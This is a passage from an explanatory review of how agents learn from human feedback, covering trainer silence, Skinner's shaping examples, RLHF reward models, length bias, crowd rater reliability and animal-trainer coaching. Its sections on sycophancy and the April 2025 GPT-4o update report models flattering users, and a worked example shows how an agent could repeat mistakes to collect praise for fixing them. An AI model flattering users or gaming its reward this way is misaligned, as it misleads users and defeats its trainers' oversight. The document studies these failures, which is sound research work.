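- responds to nearly everything: 0.855 × 0.10 = 0.086
- mainly punishes: 0.095 × 0.14 = 0.013

Dividing each product by the sum of the products gives an 88% chance that the trainer mainly rewards, a 10% chance that the trainer responds to nearly everything and a 2% chance that the trainer mainly punishes. The robot then reaches an unfamiliar junction and makes a turn that has a 50% chance of being right. If the trainer is silent, that chance falls to 16%. If the trainer had instead ignored the left turn at the first junction and punished the right turn, the same silence would have raised the chance to 84%.

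In practice nobody tells the agent any right answers, so it has to learn the moves and the trainer's habits together. The algorithm for this, I-SABL (inferring strategy-aware Bayesian learning), starts from a guess at the right moves, estimates the trainer's habits from that guess, uses those habits to improve the guess, and repeats until the guess stops changing. In each situation it chooses the move with the highest value of

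α × (rewards − punishments) + β × silences

Here α is positive, and β is positive if this trainer's silence tends to mean "right" and negative if it tends to mean "wrong". The first term is the count that Advise keeps, so I-SABL in effect adds silence to Advise as a third kind of label.

### How much feedback this saves

In the second volunteer study, people trained dogs that used either I-SABL or SABL, a version that ignores silence because it assumes the trainer responds to right and wrong moves equally often. The I-SABL dogs learned all twelve correct responses in 50% of sessions and the SABL dogs in 23%, a significant difference. The I-SABL dogs also needed significantly fewer moves to learn them. The two did about equally well until the dog had three quarters of its responses right, as expected, since an agent needs some clear feedback before it can interpret silence. Only 26 people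 completed any training in this study, and most had experience with dogs, so the trainers were the kind that suits I-SABL best.

The first volunteer study compared SABL with two agents that averaged feedback as numbers. SABL learned every response in 53% of sessions. The agent that ignored silence, as TAMER does, learned them all in 17%, and the agent that counted silence as zero in 19%, so this difference in how they treated silence had almost no effect. SABL ignored silence too, so its lead must have come from something else, perhaps from using only the last press after each move, which let trainers correct a slip immediately.

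These studies counted moves rather than key presses. The figures for feedback come from simulated trainers, who taught an agent to reach one of 48 possible goals on a 15-by-15 grid, sometimes while avoiding obstacles. The table gives the average number of steps and of rewards and punishments before the agent identified the task.

| Simulated trainer | Ignoring silence (SABL) | Interpreting silence (I-SABL) |
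|---|---|---|
| Responds to nearly everything | 47 steps, 41 responses | 44 steps, 39 responses |
| Mainly rewards | 153 steps, 71 responses | 69 steps, 54 responses |
| Mainly punishes | 191 steps, 37 responses | 76 steps, 15 responses |

Interpreting silence cut the number of responses by 60% with a trainer who mainly punishes, but hardly any real trainers behaved that way. With a trainer who mainly rewards, it cut the number by 24%, and the margins of error overlap. The number of steps fell by more than half with both kinds of trainer, and that difference is clear. Agents that mistook a mainly rewarding trainer for a mainly punishing one, or the reverse, did far worse than agents that made no assumption, and failed to learn the task in most runs.

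The simulated trainers also made random errors of the kind the algorithm assumes, and at the rate it assumes. Real trainers gave the wrong signal about 8.5% of the time in the volunteer studies and about 3.4% of the time in one of the Mechanical Turk studies. Both rates are far below what Advise was designed to handle, although telling which side a rat is coming from is an unusually easy judgement.

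The meaning of silence can also change during a session. In the first volunteer study, 85% of sessions followed one pattern throughout, but in 7% the trainer began by mainly rewarding and later punished mistakes as well. One participant started to reward right moves at random once the dog had improved, and continued to ignore wrong ones. This works well with animals, because occasional reward makes a habit last. But suppose an agent had already adopted the settings above for a mainly rewarding trainer. Each reward would multiply the odds in favour of a move by 19, and each silence would divide them by about 6. If the trainer came to reward fewer than about 38% of right moves, the agent would begin to unlearn them. I-SABL keeps revising its estimate of the trainer, which should reduce this effect, but it assumes that the trainer's habits stay the same for the whole session.

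### Trainers who stop

Most of Knox and Stone's Tetris trainers stopped giving feedback within five games. The best record of feedback declining over a longer period comes from Cobot, the LambdaMOO program.

In *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues (2000) let Cobot act on its own initiative for five months in LambdaMOO's busiest public room. Every few minutes it chose one of nine actions, such as introducing two users, raising a topic, staying quiet or starting a "roll call", a game in which one user announces an opinion and everybody who shares it joins in. Users could type commands to reward or punish Cobot, and the software also counted a hug as mild approval and a spank as mild disapproval. Cobot learned a separate set of preferences for each user and combined those of whoever was in the room.

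Cobot took 63,123 actions, and users responded to 3,171 of them, or about 5%. Of the 254 people who gave feedback, 218 responded 20 times or fewer and only 15 responded 50 times or more. The average feedback per action, counting both rewards and punishments, fell over the months.

Even users who were getting what they wanted, such as User M and User S, gave Cobot less feedback as time went on. User M, the most active trainer, responded to 594 actions and liked roll calls, which Cobot learned to choose for her 99% of the time. User S, with 69 responses, preferred remarks about the mood of the room, which Cobot learned to choose 38% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Isbell and colleagues think that satisfied users saw no need to keep rewarding Cobot or to punish an occasional mistake. They also note that people in LambdaMOO value novelty and tire of things they once enjoyed. User M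 may have had enough of roll calls, and the records don't show whether feedback fell because users were content or because they were bored.

Either way, the average reward was a poor measure of Cobot's success, because it fell while Cobot was learning its trainers' tastes. A program that treated the fall as a sign of failure would have dropped the roll calls that User M had taught it to start.

If people stop giving feedback because they are satisfied, they might continue if they don't know they are teaching. In *How humans teach agents*, Knox, Glass and colleagues told some students that a Tetris agent was learning from their feedback and told others that they were criticising a recording. The two groups, 57 students in all, gave feedback about equally often, and their agents played about equally well. On both measures, a Bayesian comparison favoured "no difference" over a difference by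 more than four to one. So hiding the teaching did not help, at least in a session this short.

### Faces and voices

A trainer who has stopped pressing keys may still smile or wince. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2020) tested whether software could use these expressions as feedback. At a science museum in Amsterdam, 561 visitors aged 6 to 72 each spent up to 15 minutes in front of a camera, training a TAMER agent to play a version of Super Mario. The researchers told some visitors that the agent would learn from their faces as well as their key presses. It actually learned only from the key presses, because reading faces accurately in real time in a museum was too hard.

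Afterwards, the researchers trained a neural network on the recordings to predict from a visitor's face whether they were pressing the positive or the negative key. It was more accurate for visitors who believed that their faces counted, apparently because they exaggerated their expressions, and for those who could see how their agent ranked against those of their family or friends. In simulation, an agent could learn from the predicted feedback alone. But the network had learned from faces at the moment of a key press, many of them deliberately expressive. An agent would need to read the faces of bored visitors who have stopped pressing, which may reveal much less.

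Tone of voice has a similar limit, since it can only add information to feedback the trainer gives. In *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning*, 14 teachers guided a character on a grid by saying only "yes" or "no", while a hidden person moved it. Thirteen of the 14 said "no" significantly more loudly than "yes". Loudness would help an agent further only if it reflected how good or bad a move was, which it did for a few teachers but not for the group as a whole. One teacher showed the opposite pattern. Adding tone to TAMER improved learning from the recordings of three of the four teachers whose data were complete enough to test. The teachers were told to speak as they would to a two-year-old, so everyday speech may carry a weaker signal.

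### The parent who answers only shouts

Skinner's 1951 article ends with a child who seems to delight in annoying its parents. The child's mother is busy and answers only when it raises its voice. Her attention reinforces the louder calls, so the child's usual volume rises. She gets used to the new level and again answers only louder calls, so the child gets louder still. An unpleasant tone also attracts her attention, so the child's voice becomes more grating.

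The mother is shaping this behaviour by accident. Skinner compares the process to his method for teaching a dog to hold its head high, in which the trainer keeps raising the line that the head must cross. Like a good trainer, the mother raises her criterion step by step, but for behaviour she dislikes. Skinner's remedy is for her to answer most calls made in an acceptable voice and never to reward the annoying ones. Even occasional rewards would make the shouting last, because of the partial reinforcement effect, so a mother who ignores nine shouts and answers the tenth is making the problem more persistent.

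Skinner offered this as an interpretation and reported no measurements of any child. Knox and colleagues cite classroom research which found that children who often misbehave get more attention from teachers. Most of those studies are correlational, so the attention could be a result of the misbehaviour, a cause of it, or both.

### An agent that played worse when ignored

Experimenters can program an agent to misbehave on a random schedule, which they can't ask of real children. Knox and colleagues had 79 students train TAMER agents to play Tetris. One group of agents always made the move with the highest predicted reward. A second group played worse when their trainers gave less feedback. The software measured how often the trainer responded and weighted recent moves so heavily that, after steady feedback, one move without feedback cut the measured rate from 100% to 20%, and a second cut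 it to 4%. As the rate fell, the agent became more likely to pick a move it ranked lower, sometimes the worst one. Each agent in a third group copied the lapses of an agent in the second, so it played badly just as often but not in response to its own trainer.

The researchers expected the responsive agents to get the most feedback and to learn the most from it. But across all the students, the amount of feedback did not differ significantly between the groups. The agents that always made their best move learned to play significantly better than the agents in the other two groups.

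Knox and colleagues emphasise a result from a smaller comparison. Trainers can't notice a lapse by an agent that already plays badly, so the comparison included only trainers whose agents had learned to clear more than ten lines a game. The ten trainers of responsive agents gave somewhat more feedback than the 16 trainers of agents that always made their best move, but the difference fell short of the usual standard of significance (p < 0.1). Knox and colleagues describe this as the first causal evidence that misbehaviour increases a teacher's attention. That claim is too strong for a marginal result in a group selected after training by how well the training had gone. The experiment makes the effect plausible and shows more firmly that playing badly to get feedback has a downside.

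The extra feedback may have been less useful because it concerned bad moves, while a Tetris agent mostly needs to learn which of several good moves is best. Trainers may also have become frustrated and judged less carefully. Knox and colleagues suggest separating these explanations by replacing the students' feedback on the same moves with scores from a fixed formula. If the agents still played worse, the choice of moves would be the cause.

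### Agents that could learn to seek attention

The researchers programmed the Tetris agents to misbehave when ignored, whereas Skinner's child learned to do so. Whether an agent could also learn this depends on what its software counts as reward.

A scolding may reinforce a child's behaviour because it is still attention. An agent trained with separate reward and punishment keys is partly protected from this, because a press of the punishment key always counts as a negative number and the agent learns to avoid what caused it. The protection disappears if a designer rewards the agent for getting a response of any kind, for example to keep users engaged. Punishment would then strengthen the behaviour that provoked it. Software that has to guess what a response means can also mistake approval for punishment. Cobot's users sometimes expressed approval and disapproval playfully, so a spank that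 the software counted as punishment may have been a sign of affection.

A far-sighted agent could learn to seek attention even with two ordinary keys. Suppose a trainer ignores steady good work, gives −1 for a mistake and +1 for each of the two steps that put it right. If the agent counts silence as zero, steady good work earns it nothing. One mistake and its repair earn

−1 + γ + γ²

which is 0.71 if γ is 0.9 and −0.25 if γ is 0.5. Any agent with a γ above about 0.62 would therefore do better by making the mistake over and over. This is another positive circuit, and the trainer creates it by falling silent when things go well. In Ho and colleagues' garden, phasing out praise for correct steps made the loop through the flowerbeds less profitable. Here it does harm unless the trainer also stops praising repairs. The example is an inference from the arithmetic, and nobody seems to have tested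 it with people.

TAMER maximises only the immediate reward, so it would not make a mistake to get the praise that follows. It could still learn to be a nuisance, like Skinner's child, if the trainer pressed the reward key for a loud signal and ignored a quiet one.

Knox and colleagues caution that an agent able to manipulate its trainer should not always do so, because giving feedback takes effort. They suggest that an agent could seek feedback only when it is unsure of its choice. Peng and colleagues' virtual dog did nearly this. It slowed down when it was unsure, which drew feedback without it having to do anything wrong.

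## Ratings and comparisons collected from many people

A live trainer has to keep watching the agent and react in time. Developers of chatbots and some robots instead show each person two finished outputs, such as two answers to the same question or two short clips of a robot, and ask which is better. They fit a reward model to these choices, then train the system to earn high scores from the model. Hundreds of people may take part in this procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

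Collecting ratings and comparisons from many people removes some of the errors that animal trainers warn about, but not all of them. It also relies on the hope that different people's mistakes will cancel out, which a dog owner training alone cannot count on.

### From choices to scores

The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which Tien and colleagues' reward models also used. It can be written so that the probability of picking output A over output B depends only on the gap between their scores, r(A) and r(B):

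P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The gap between two chess players' ratings predicts who will win in much the same way.

Suppose a chatbot answers a question twice, and the reward model scores answer A at 2 and answer B at 1. The formula gives a 73% chance that a rater picks A, but the rater picks B. Training then moves each score by the step size times the predicted probability of the answer the rater rejected. With a step size of 0.5, A falls by 0.37 to 1.63 and B rises to 1.37, so the chance of picking A drops to 57%. If the rater had picked A, each score would have moved by only 0.13. When many people compare the same two answers and 60% of them pick A, the gap between the scores settles at ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. In practice the reward model is a neural network, so each choice also changes the scores of similar answers.

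The system then learns from the scores. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company prompts its language model, rates the responses, and adjusts the model to make highly rated responses more likely.

### Contractors and two-second clips

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used people's comparisons of short video clips to teach agents eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games without showing them the task's reward. Contractors read a description of one or two sentences, then watched pairs of clips lasting one to two seconds. For each pair, they picked the better clip, called the two equal, or said that they couldn't compare them. Each choice took three to five seconds on average. The agent kept learning while the contractors worked, so new clips showed its latest behaviour.

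In the robot tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons did nearly as well as those trained on the true reward. Depending on the task, human choices ranged from half as efficient as error-free synthetic ones to equally efficient. In the Atari games, people made 5,500 comparisons per game, which often worked about as well as 40% fewer synthetic comparisons. Christiano and colleagues suggest that this was because contractors made mistakes, disagreed with each other, or worked at an uneven pace. Each result with human feedback comes from a single run, so the figures for any one game are unreliable.

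Human labels sometimes worked better than synthetic ones. The researchers asked contractors to prefer clips in which a four-legged robot stood upright, which turned out to help it learn to move. In the racing game Enduro, contractors tended to pick clips in which the car got closer to overtaking, much as Skinner clicked for a step towards the cupboard.

The software also allowed for slips by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time. When a contractor picks a clip that scores 5 points lower than the other, this assumption reduces the choice's effect on the scores to about a ninth of what it would otherwise be.

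### What judging finished work changes

Reaction time no longer matters, but a comparison doesn't show which part of an output earned the approval. Suppose a rater picks a long answer for its clear opening, and its fourth paragraph contains a wrong date. Training then makes the wrong date more likely too, unless raters notice such mistakes often enough in other comparisons. Shorter outputs make it easier to tell which part earned the approval, but they are harder to judge. Christiano and colleagues found that a longer clip gave more information per comparison but less per frame, and that contractors needed some time to understand what was happening in even a very short clip.

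Raters can't praise too freely either, since adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change the gap between them. But this also means the scores have no natural zero. If a reward model scores every moment of play above zero, an agent that adds up the scores gains by never finishing, as it does with a generous live trainer. Christiano and colleagues shifted the scores so that they averaged zero. They also hid the end of each Atari game from the agent, so that play looked like one continuous episode. They did this because an ending could reveal what the task was, but the change resembles Knox and Stone's remedy for positive circuits.

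Comparisons also raise the standard as the system improves, as a percentile schedule does, because people choose the better of two recent outputs however good or bad both are. This works only if people keep comparing new outputs. In one test, Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training. Some agents then learned to avoid losing points in the table-tennis game Pong but not to score, which led to endless rallies.

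Strict and lenient raters may give the same answer very different marks and still agree on which of two answers is better. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons because people were much more consistent when comparing than when scoring. But comparisons can't resolve disagreements between people who want different things. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) suggests that crowd labels may mix several preferences, which methods designed for one annotator can struggle to capture.

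Comparisons don't remove every change over time either. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) examines bias that comes from the rater's state rather than from an answer's agreement with the user. For example, a tired rater who skims could choose a different answer, because a skimmed answer may look better than it is.

### Crowds that guide robots

In some designs, a mistaken comparison can't directly reward a wrong action. In *Breadcrumbs to the Goal*, Torne, Balsells and colleagues (2023) asked 109 people in 13 countries to help a simulated robot arm open a sliding cabinet, a microwave and a hinged cabinet. For each comparison, volunteers saw two images of the kitchen and clicked on the one closer to the finished task, or on "I don't know". The researchers suggested that each person make 30 comparisons, which took less than two minutes on average and could be done at any time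 of day.

The software uses these choices only to decide where the robot should explore. It estimates how close each state the robot has visited is to the goal, sends the robot back to one that looks close, and lets it try random actions from there. The robot learns its actions separately, through *hindsight relabelling*. The software treats the place where each attempt ended as if it had been the goal, which turns the attempt into a correct example of how to get there. A mistaken comparison therefore makes the robot waste time in the wrong part of the kitchen, but doesn't teach it to prefer that part. When Torne and colleagues added a lot of noise to the feedback in simulation, the agent took longer to learn but still succeeded.

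The crowd's 2,678 labels gave better results than labels from a formula. They also did better than 1,670 labels from four people, but the larger number of labels could explain that difference. The volunteers were acquaintances of the researchers' collaborators, and 39% had a graduate or professional degree, so they were not typical lay trainers. The method also requires the robot to recognise when it has reached the goal, so it would be hard to apply to a goal such as writing a tactful letter.

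Balsells, Torne and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Robotic Reinforcement Learning with Asynchronous Human Feedback*, extended the method to robots that nobody returns to the start after each attempt. In a simulated building with four rooms, they compared four sources of feedback:

| Source | People | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk | 66 | 445 |
| University mailing list, mostly experts in computing or robotics | 29 | 752 |
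| One lay acquaintance | 1 | 327 |
| One expert who knew the project | 1 | 341 |

The agents learned successfully from every source, and Balsells and colleagues saw no loss from using lay people. But they had screened the Mechanical Turk workers by mixing four questions with known answers into each set of twelve, and had rejected 12 of the original 78. The task was also easy, since workers only had to judge which of two positions was nearer a goal. The study therefore shows that screened lay people can do a simple job as well as experts, but it provides less evidence about harder judgements.

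The researchers then placed a real wheeled robot in a furnished room and gave it about ten demonstrations to start from. Over eight hours, 40 Mechanical Turk workers supplied 453 comparisons, which helped the robot learn to cross the room.

### Larger sets of crowd labels

*Uni-RLHF* (2024) describes a larger collection, in which about 100 paid workers with no experience in robotics or reinforcement learning compared clips from standard datasets. In this study, the comparisons determined the reward. On nine simulated walking and running tasks, one combination of algorithm and reward model averaged 73.3 with crowd labels, 73.7 with synthetic labels and 81.6 with the true reward. Other algorithms gave less even results.

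The researchers also report that crowd labels consistently beat synthetic ones in five Atari games. The advantage is clear only in Breakout, where crowd labels scored 33.5 and synthetic labels 3.0. The difference was tiny in three of the other games, and in Q*bert it was small enough that it could be due to chance, with only three runs per condition.

Human labels can agree with the task's reward much less often than these scores suggest. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) checked human labels for two tasks in which a robot hand manipulates a pen. The labels contradicted the task's reward in 60% of comparisons for one dataset and 55% for the other. The paper calls these contradictions noise, and in its simulations all the methods performed worse as the share of wrong labels approached 50%.

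But people who guessed would be wrong only half the time, so a rate of 60% suggests that the labellers were judging by something the reward didn't measure, or couldn't see something it did. *Uni-RLHF* includes the same two tasks, and agents trained on them did about as well with crowd labels as with synthetic ones. Perhaps the human labels contained useful information that the reward left out, or perhaps the recorded behaviour was good enough for agents to learn from even with a poor reward.

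### Longer answers

Answer length in language models is the best-known example of a feature that accompanies approval and then comes to dominate a model's behavior. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects the evidence. In preference datasets, long answers are more common among the chosen answers than among the rejected ones. Reward models learn to treat length as a sign of quality, and training then greatly amplifies an initially slight tendency.

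Tien and colleagues' robot arm came to spin in the same way. A chatbot can add another paragraph whenever paragraphs raise its score.

*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) cautions, however, that people often prefer detailed answers for good reasons, and sometimes ask for them. A thorough explanation with evidence has to be longer than a vague one, so a designer who removes all credit for length may also remove some credit for quality.

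Attempts to correct the bias confirm this. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes work by Bu and others, who examined balancing the lengths of answers in the training data and giving the reward model a separate output for length. Both remedies weakened the link between length and reward, but the reward models became worse at predicting people's choices and failed more than twice as often on prompts where people wanted the longer answer.

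Correcting a preference for length can also go too far. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that an older reward model could not tell right answers from wrong ones when their lengths were normal, but usually picked the right answer when it was wordy. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the data to remove the preference for length, gave higher scores to short wrong answers than to longer correct ones.

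Length is only one such feature. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) studies five biases in these models, including biases toward lists, jargon and flattery, and suggests that some of the five come from annotators' preferences.

### From a slight preference to a habit

Sycophancy is a system's tendency to agree with or flatter its users at the expense of the truth. *Rater State Bias* cites an analysis by Sharma and others, who found that people comparing answers were more likely to choose one that matched the user's views. Even a weak preference of this kind can make a system sycophantic, because training can turn a small difference in score into a large difference in behaviour.

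Developers usually penalise a model for straying from its original behaviour. If π₀(y) is the original probability of answer y and β is the strength of the penalty, the best policy under the penalty is

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β)

Suppose a user states something false, and the original model is equally likely to agree with it or correct it. If 55% of raters prefer the answer that agrees, a preference that a small survey might miss, the Bradley–Terry gap is ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.20. With β at 0.1, training raises the odds of agreeing from 1 to e², so the model agrees about 88% of the time. With β at 0.05, it agrees about 98% of the time.

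*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) works out the general conditions under which training makes a model agree more. According to the summary in *Rater State Bias*, the direction of the change depends on the covariance between agreement and the learned reward across the original model's answers. Roughly, training increases agreement if the answers that agree have a higher average reward than those that don't.

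That condition can hold even if raters don't like flattery. Users are often right, so an answer that agrees with them is often a good one, and a reward model could learn to treat agreement as a sign of quality. This is an inference from how the models learn. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) adds that larger models can be more sycophantic because they are better at working out what a user believes.

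### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing it three days later.

The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down responses, which OpenAI said can favour agreeable answers. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. In OpenAI's early assessment, each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The thumbs data was therefore probably one cause among several, and OpenAI did not report an experiment that separated them.

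The results of OpenAI's standard tests before release looked good, but none of the tests measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the model and seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, though they were mostly concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI released the update because of the users' response and later called that decision wrong.

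The user trial could hardly have caught the problem, because it relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had helped train the model. If people reward flattery during training, they will reward it again during the test. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Skinner's busy mother made a similar mistake. She answered her child's shouts because that brought a minute of peace, and found out only later that she had taught the child to shout.

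### Training on users' reactions

Paid raters answer every question, but most chatbot users give no feedback, so silence is again a problem. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes how Meta trained a reward model on "Love" reactions, which users of its chatbot could give by holding a finger on a message. Meta labeled each message 1 if it received the reaction and 0 if it did not. A useful answer to a user who never gives reactions therefore gets the same label as a bad answer.

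The model can still rank answers correctly if people react to good answers more often than to bad ones. But it will also learn whatever else makes people react. If users give hearts often in affectionate chats and rarely when they ask about tax, the model will treat affection as a sign of quality. Meta trained the chatbot on a combination of this model, a second based on expert annotators' comparisons, and a third that detected harmful answers.

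*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), also about chatbots at Meta, reports what such signals can teach. Its reward models for thumbs-up and for continuing the conversation largely agreed with a model trained on preferences, but they had four faults that made them unsafe to train on directly:

- Users often ignored an early clarifying question and pressed thumbs-up for the concrete answer that followed. The reward model therefore favoured long answers over questions.
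- Users typically gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when pleasantries such as "have a good night" are common. The reward model learned to favour flattery.
- The proportion of positive to negative responses varied between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation. The reward model could score well by recognising the type of conversation.
- The reward model gave too much weight to signs that the user was already satisfied with earlier messages, and too little to the quality of the latest one.

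The first two faults are familiar from animal training. A late reward fails to reinforce the question that made the answer possible, just as a late biscuit fails to reinforce the sit. The farewell gets credit because it is closest to the reward, as happened with the head movements that Ferster and Skinner's pigeons made beside the key. The software records exactly which message the user marked, but the error remains because the user was approving of the whole conversation.

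The developers stopped training directly on these signals after an attempt to use them in one version failed. They now use the signals only as additional scores for ranking candidate answers.

### When a crowd cancels its mistakes

The arithmetic behind using many raters is much older than machine learning. If each person is right more often than not, and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is more accurate than one person. The table compares raters who each have a 70% chance of picking the better answer with raters who each have only a 40% chance because the worse answer is flattering.

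| Number of raters | Majority right, ordinary mistakes | Majority right, shared liking for flattery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% |
| 3 | 78% | 35% |
| 5 | 84% | 32% |
| 11 | 92% | 25% |
| 101 | over 99.99% | 2% |

With ordinary mistakes, eleven people are much better than one. With a shared bias, a larger crowd is more reliably wrong.

Real sets of questions include some with a flattering wrong answer and some without. Suppose that a fifth of the questions have one, and that each rater answers those correctly 40% of the time and the rest correctly 77.5% of the time. Each rater is still right 70% of the time overall, so a check of individual accuracy wouldn't reveal the bias. The majority of a crowd of 101 gets nearly all the ordinary questions right and nearly all the flattering ones wrong, so its overall accuracy is about 80%, and adding more people can't improve it.

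Many developers fit the reward model to every individual choice instead of taking a vote, but the result is similar. If 60% of people prefer the flattering answer, the model scores it about 0.41 higher, whether a hundred people compare the answers or a million. Adding people only makes the estimate of the bias more precise, and training then enlarges the bias.

### Estimating who is reliable

A designer can improve on a simple vote by giving more accurate raters more weight. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) does this for Advise. Advise originally needed a single known value of C, the probability that a label is correct. The new version estimates a separate C for each trainer during training, along with which actions are right.

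A label of "right" multiplies the odds in favour of an action by 9 if the trainer is right 90% of the time (C = 0.9), but by only 1.5 if the trainer is right 60% of the time (C = 0.6). If the odds start even and the better trainer approves of an action that five of the weaker ones reject, the odds end up at 9/1.5⁵, or about 1.2, still slightly in favour. A trainer who is wrong 90% of the time is as useful as one who is right 90% of the time, because the program can reverse the labels.

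A program can estimate how reliable raters are from how often they agree with one another, with no prior information about them. If raters make errors independently, two who are each right 90% of the time will agree on 82% of comparisons. A rater who is right 90% of the time will agree with one who is right 60% of the time on 58% of comparisons, and two who are each right 60% of the time will agree on 52%. The rater who agrees most with everyone else is therefore probably the most accurate.

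Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024) use this idea in *Crowd-PrefRL* to weight comparisons by agreement among raters. They simulated crowds of 7, 11 and 15 raters, most of whom made mistakes in 15–40% of comparisons, close to the 12–37% that an earlier study had found in people. In about 90% of these crowds, weighting by agreement produced fewer errors than a majority vote, and it almost always beat the best single rater. The improvement was mostly under four percentage points. It was larger when the raters differed more in accuracy, and in those crowds the trained agents also performed better.

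The method requires every rater to judge every pair, which would be expensive with real people. It also assumes that raters make independent errors and that most of them judge by the intended standard. If three out of five raters always pick the longer answer, they agree perfectly, so the method will rate them as the most reliable and the two careful raters as unreliable. This follows from how the method works, but Chhan and colleagues did not test such a majority. Erskine and colleagues also used simulated trainers, so neither study shows how well these estimates work on human errors.

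Raters sometimes disagree because they want different things. In another simulation, Chhan and colleagues had 11 raters who wanted a hopping robot to move forward fast and four who wanted it to jump high. Early in training, the weights separated the two groups. The separation disappeared once the robot could do both at once, because the groups' choices no longer conflicted. In a crowd of 150, the software sorted the raters into two groups and recovered each group's preferences with an error of about 1% or less. A designer could then train a robot for each group, whereas a majority vote would have overruled the raters who wanted the robot to jump.

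### Errors that experts share

Replacing lay raters with experts helps only if the experts don't make the same mistakes. On simple visual judgements, lay raters may make few mistakes to begin with. Balsells and colleagues' agents learned as well from screened lay people as from experts, and *Uni-RLHF* reports 98% agreement between workers and experts on a driving task after the workers had seen examples and the researchers had filtered out poor labels.

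The preference for flattery is harder to attribute to lay error. OpenAI's expert testers noticed something that its users did not, which suggests that part of the error came from users' lack of expertise. But the testers didn't identify it as sycophancy, and the specialists who ran the release overruled them. The preference for longer answers also appears in data from paid annotators, who have more reason than ordinary users to judge carefully. To measure how much of either bias is lay error, researchers could vary the length or flattery of answers and have lay people and experts compare the same ones.

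Other failures occur even when every judgement is correct. The endless rallies in Pong came from synthetic labels that always matched the game's score, so more or better raters would not have helped.

There are also things that nobody can judge from a clip. The standard robot tasks that Christiano and colleagues used penalise large torques, the twisting forces at a robot's joints. The researchers removed this penalty because a person can't see torque in a video. Even a robotics engineer would have had to guess from the same two-second clip.

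## Whether trainers can be taught to do better

Many training errors are faults of technique, such as giving a biscuit too late or never raising the criterion, and people may be able to unlearn these, though no teaching would let a rater see torque in a video. Researchers who work with animals have tested whether instruction helps by scoring what trainers do before and after it.

### Instructions, videos and feedback

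Most owners teach themselves. The dog owners and trainers Browne surveyed rated their own experience as their most valuable source of information, closely followed by cheap or free sources such as books, conversations and the internet. She then examined five popular dog-training books. Academic research supported some of their advice, but the books were inconsistent, and some lacked the detail a reader would need to follow them.

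Written instructions may not be enough. Howard and DiGennaro Reed (2014), in *Training shelter volunteers to teach dog compliance*, taught volunteers at an animal shelter a set procedure for training dogs to sit and to wait, and scored how accurately each volunteer followed it. Accuracy was low at first and stayed low with written instructions. A video raised it, but the volunteers reached the target accuracy only after someone demonstrated the steps and gave them feedback on their own attempts. In every volunteer-dog pair, the dog obeyed more often when the volunteer was more accurate.

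The volunteers could also use the procedure with a dog they had not met. But those who had learned to teach "sit" did not use the procedure to teach "wait", although the two lessons had the same form.

The same two researchers found a similar pattern with a procedure for walking dogs and keeping them occupied. In *An Evaluation of Training Procedures for Animal Shelter Volunteers* (2015), volunteers carried out 55% of the steps correctly after the shelter's usual training, 75% after a video course and 91% with coaching. The improvement remained a month later. Only three volunteers finished the study, and two of them met its standard of 85% correct with no safety errors.

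Pfaller-Sadovsky, Arnott and Hurtado-Parrado (2019), in *Using Principles from Applied Behaviour Analysis to Address an Undesired Behaviour*, coached four owners whose dogs jumped up at them. Tests had shown that three of the dogs jumped to get an object such as a toy and the fourth for attention. Each owner had to come through the front door and then, for a minute, alternate between giving the dog what it wanted for ten seconds and ignoring it for ten seconds. The owner did this whatever the dog did, so jumping no longer earned anything extra.

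The owners carried out between 33% and 83% of the procedure correctly, both after spoken instructions and after a later demonstration on a life-size stuffed dog. They then practised on the stuffed dog while a researcher corrected their mistakes, and all four performed perfectly within five sessions. Five weeks later, without further coaching, they scored between 83% and 100%. Three of the dogs jumped less during the training, but the fourth jumped about as often as before.

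All four owners nevertheless said that spoken instructions would have been enough. Their scores contradict this, so asking trainers is a poor way to find out whether they need coaching. According to *Using Owner Return as a Reinforcer to Operantly Treat Separation-Related Problem Behavior*, owners also sometimes report success when there is none, especially if they have put effort into the treatment.

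All three coaching studies were small, and because they introduced feedback last, they can't show how well it would work without the earlier lessons. The owners' task was also easy, because they only had to follow a clock. Rewarding a dog for sitting probably takes more practice, because the owner has to recognise a sit and respond in time.

The effects of a single practice session may not last. *A Multi-Site Feasibility Assessment* describes a workshop for animal shelters on how to introduce dogs to possible adopters. It had about an hour each of slides, role-play with live dogs and discussion. Afterwards, staff and volunteers forgot parts of the procedure, disagreed about it and gradually changed it, and no shelter's adoptions rose.

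### Coaching at a distance

People who train agents often work online, where nobody can coach them in person. Grimm-Seyfarth, Harms and colleagues (2026), in *Opportunities and challenges in training volunteer wildlife detection dog-handler teams*, tried to coach dog owners largely by video. Thirty volunteers in Germany, one of whom trained two dogs, set out to teach their pets to find invasive plants. Two professional trainers gave them a step-by-step plan and, for about six months, held monthly online seminars and commented on videos of their exercises.

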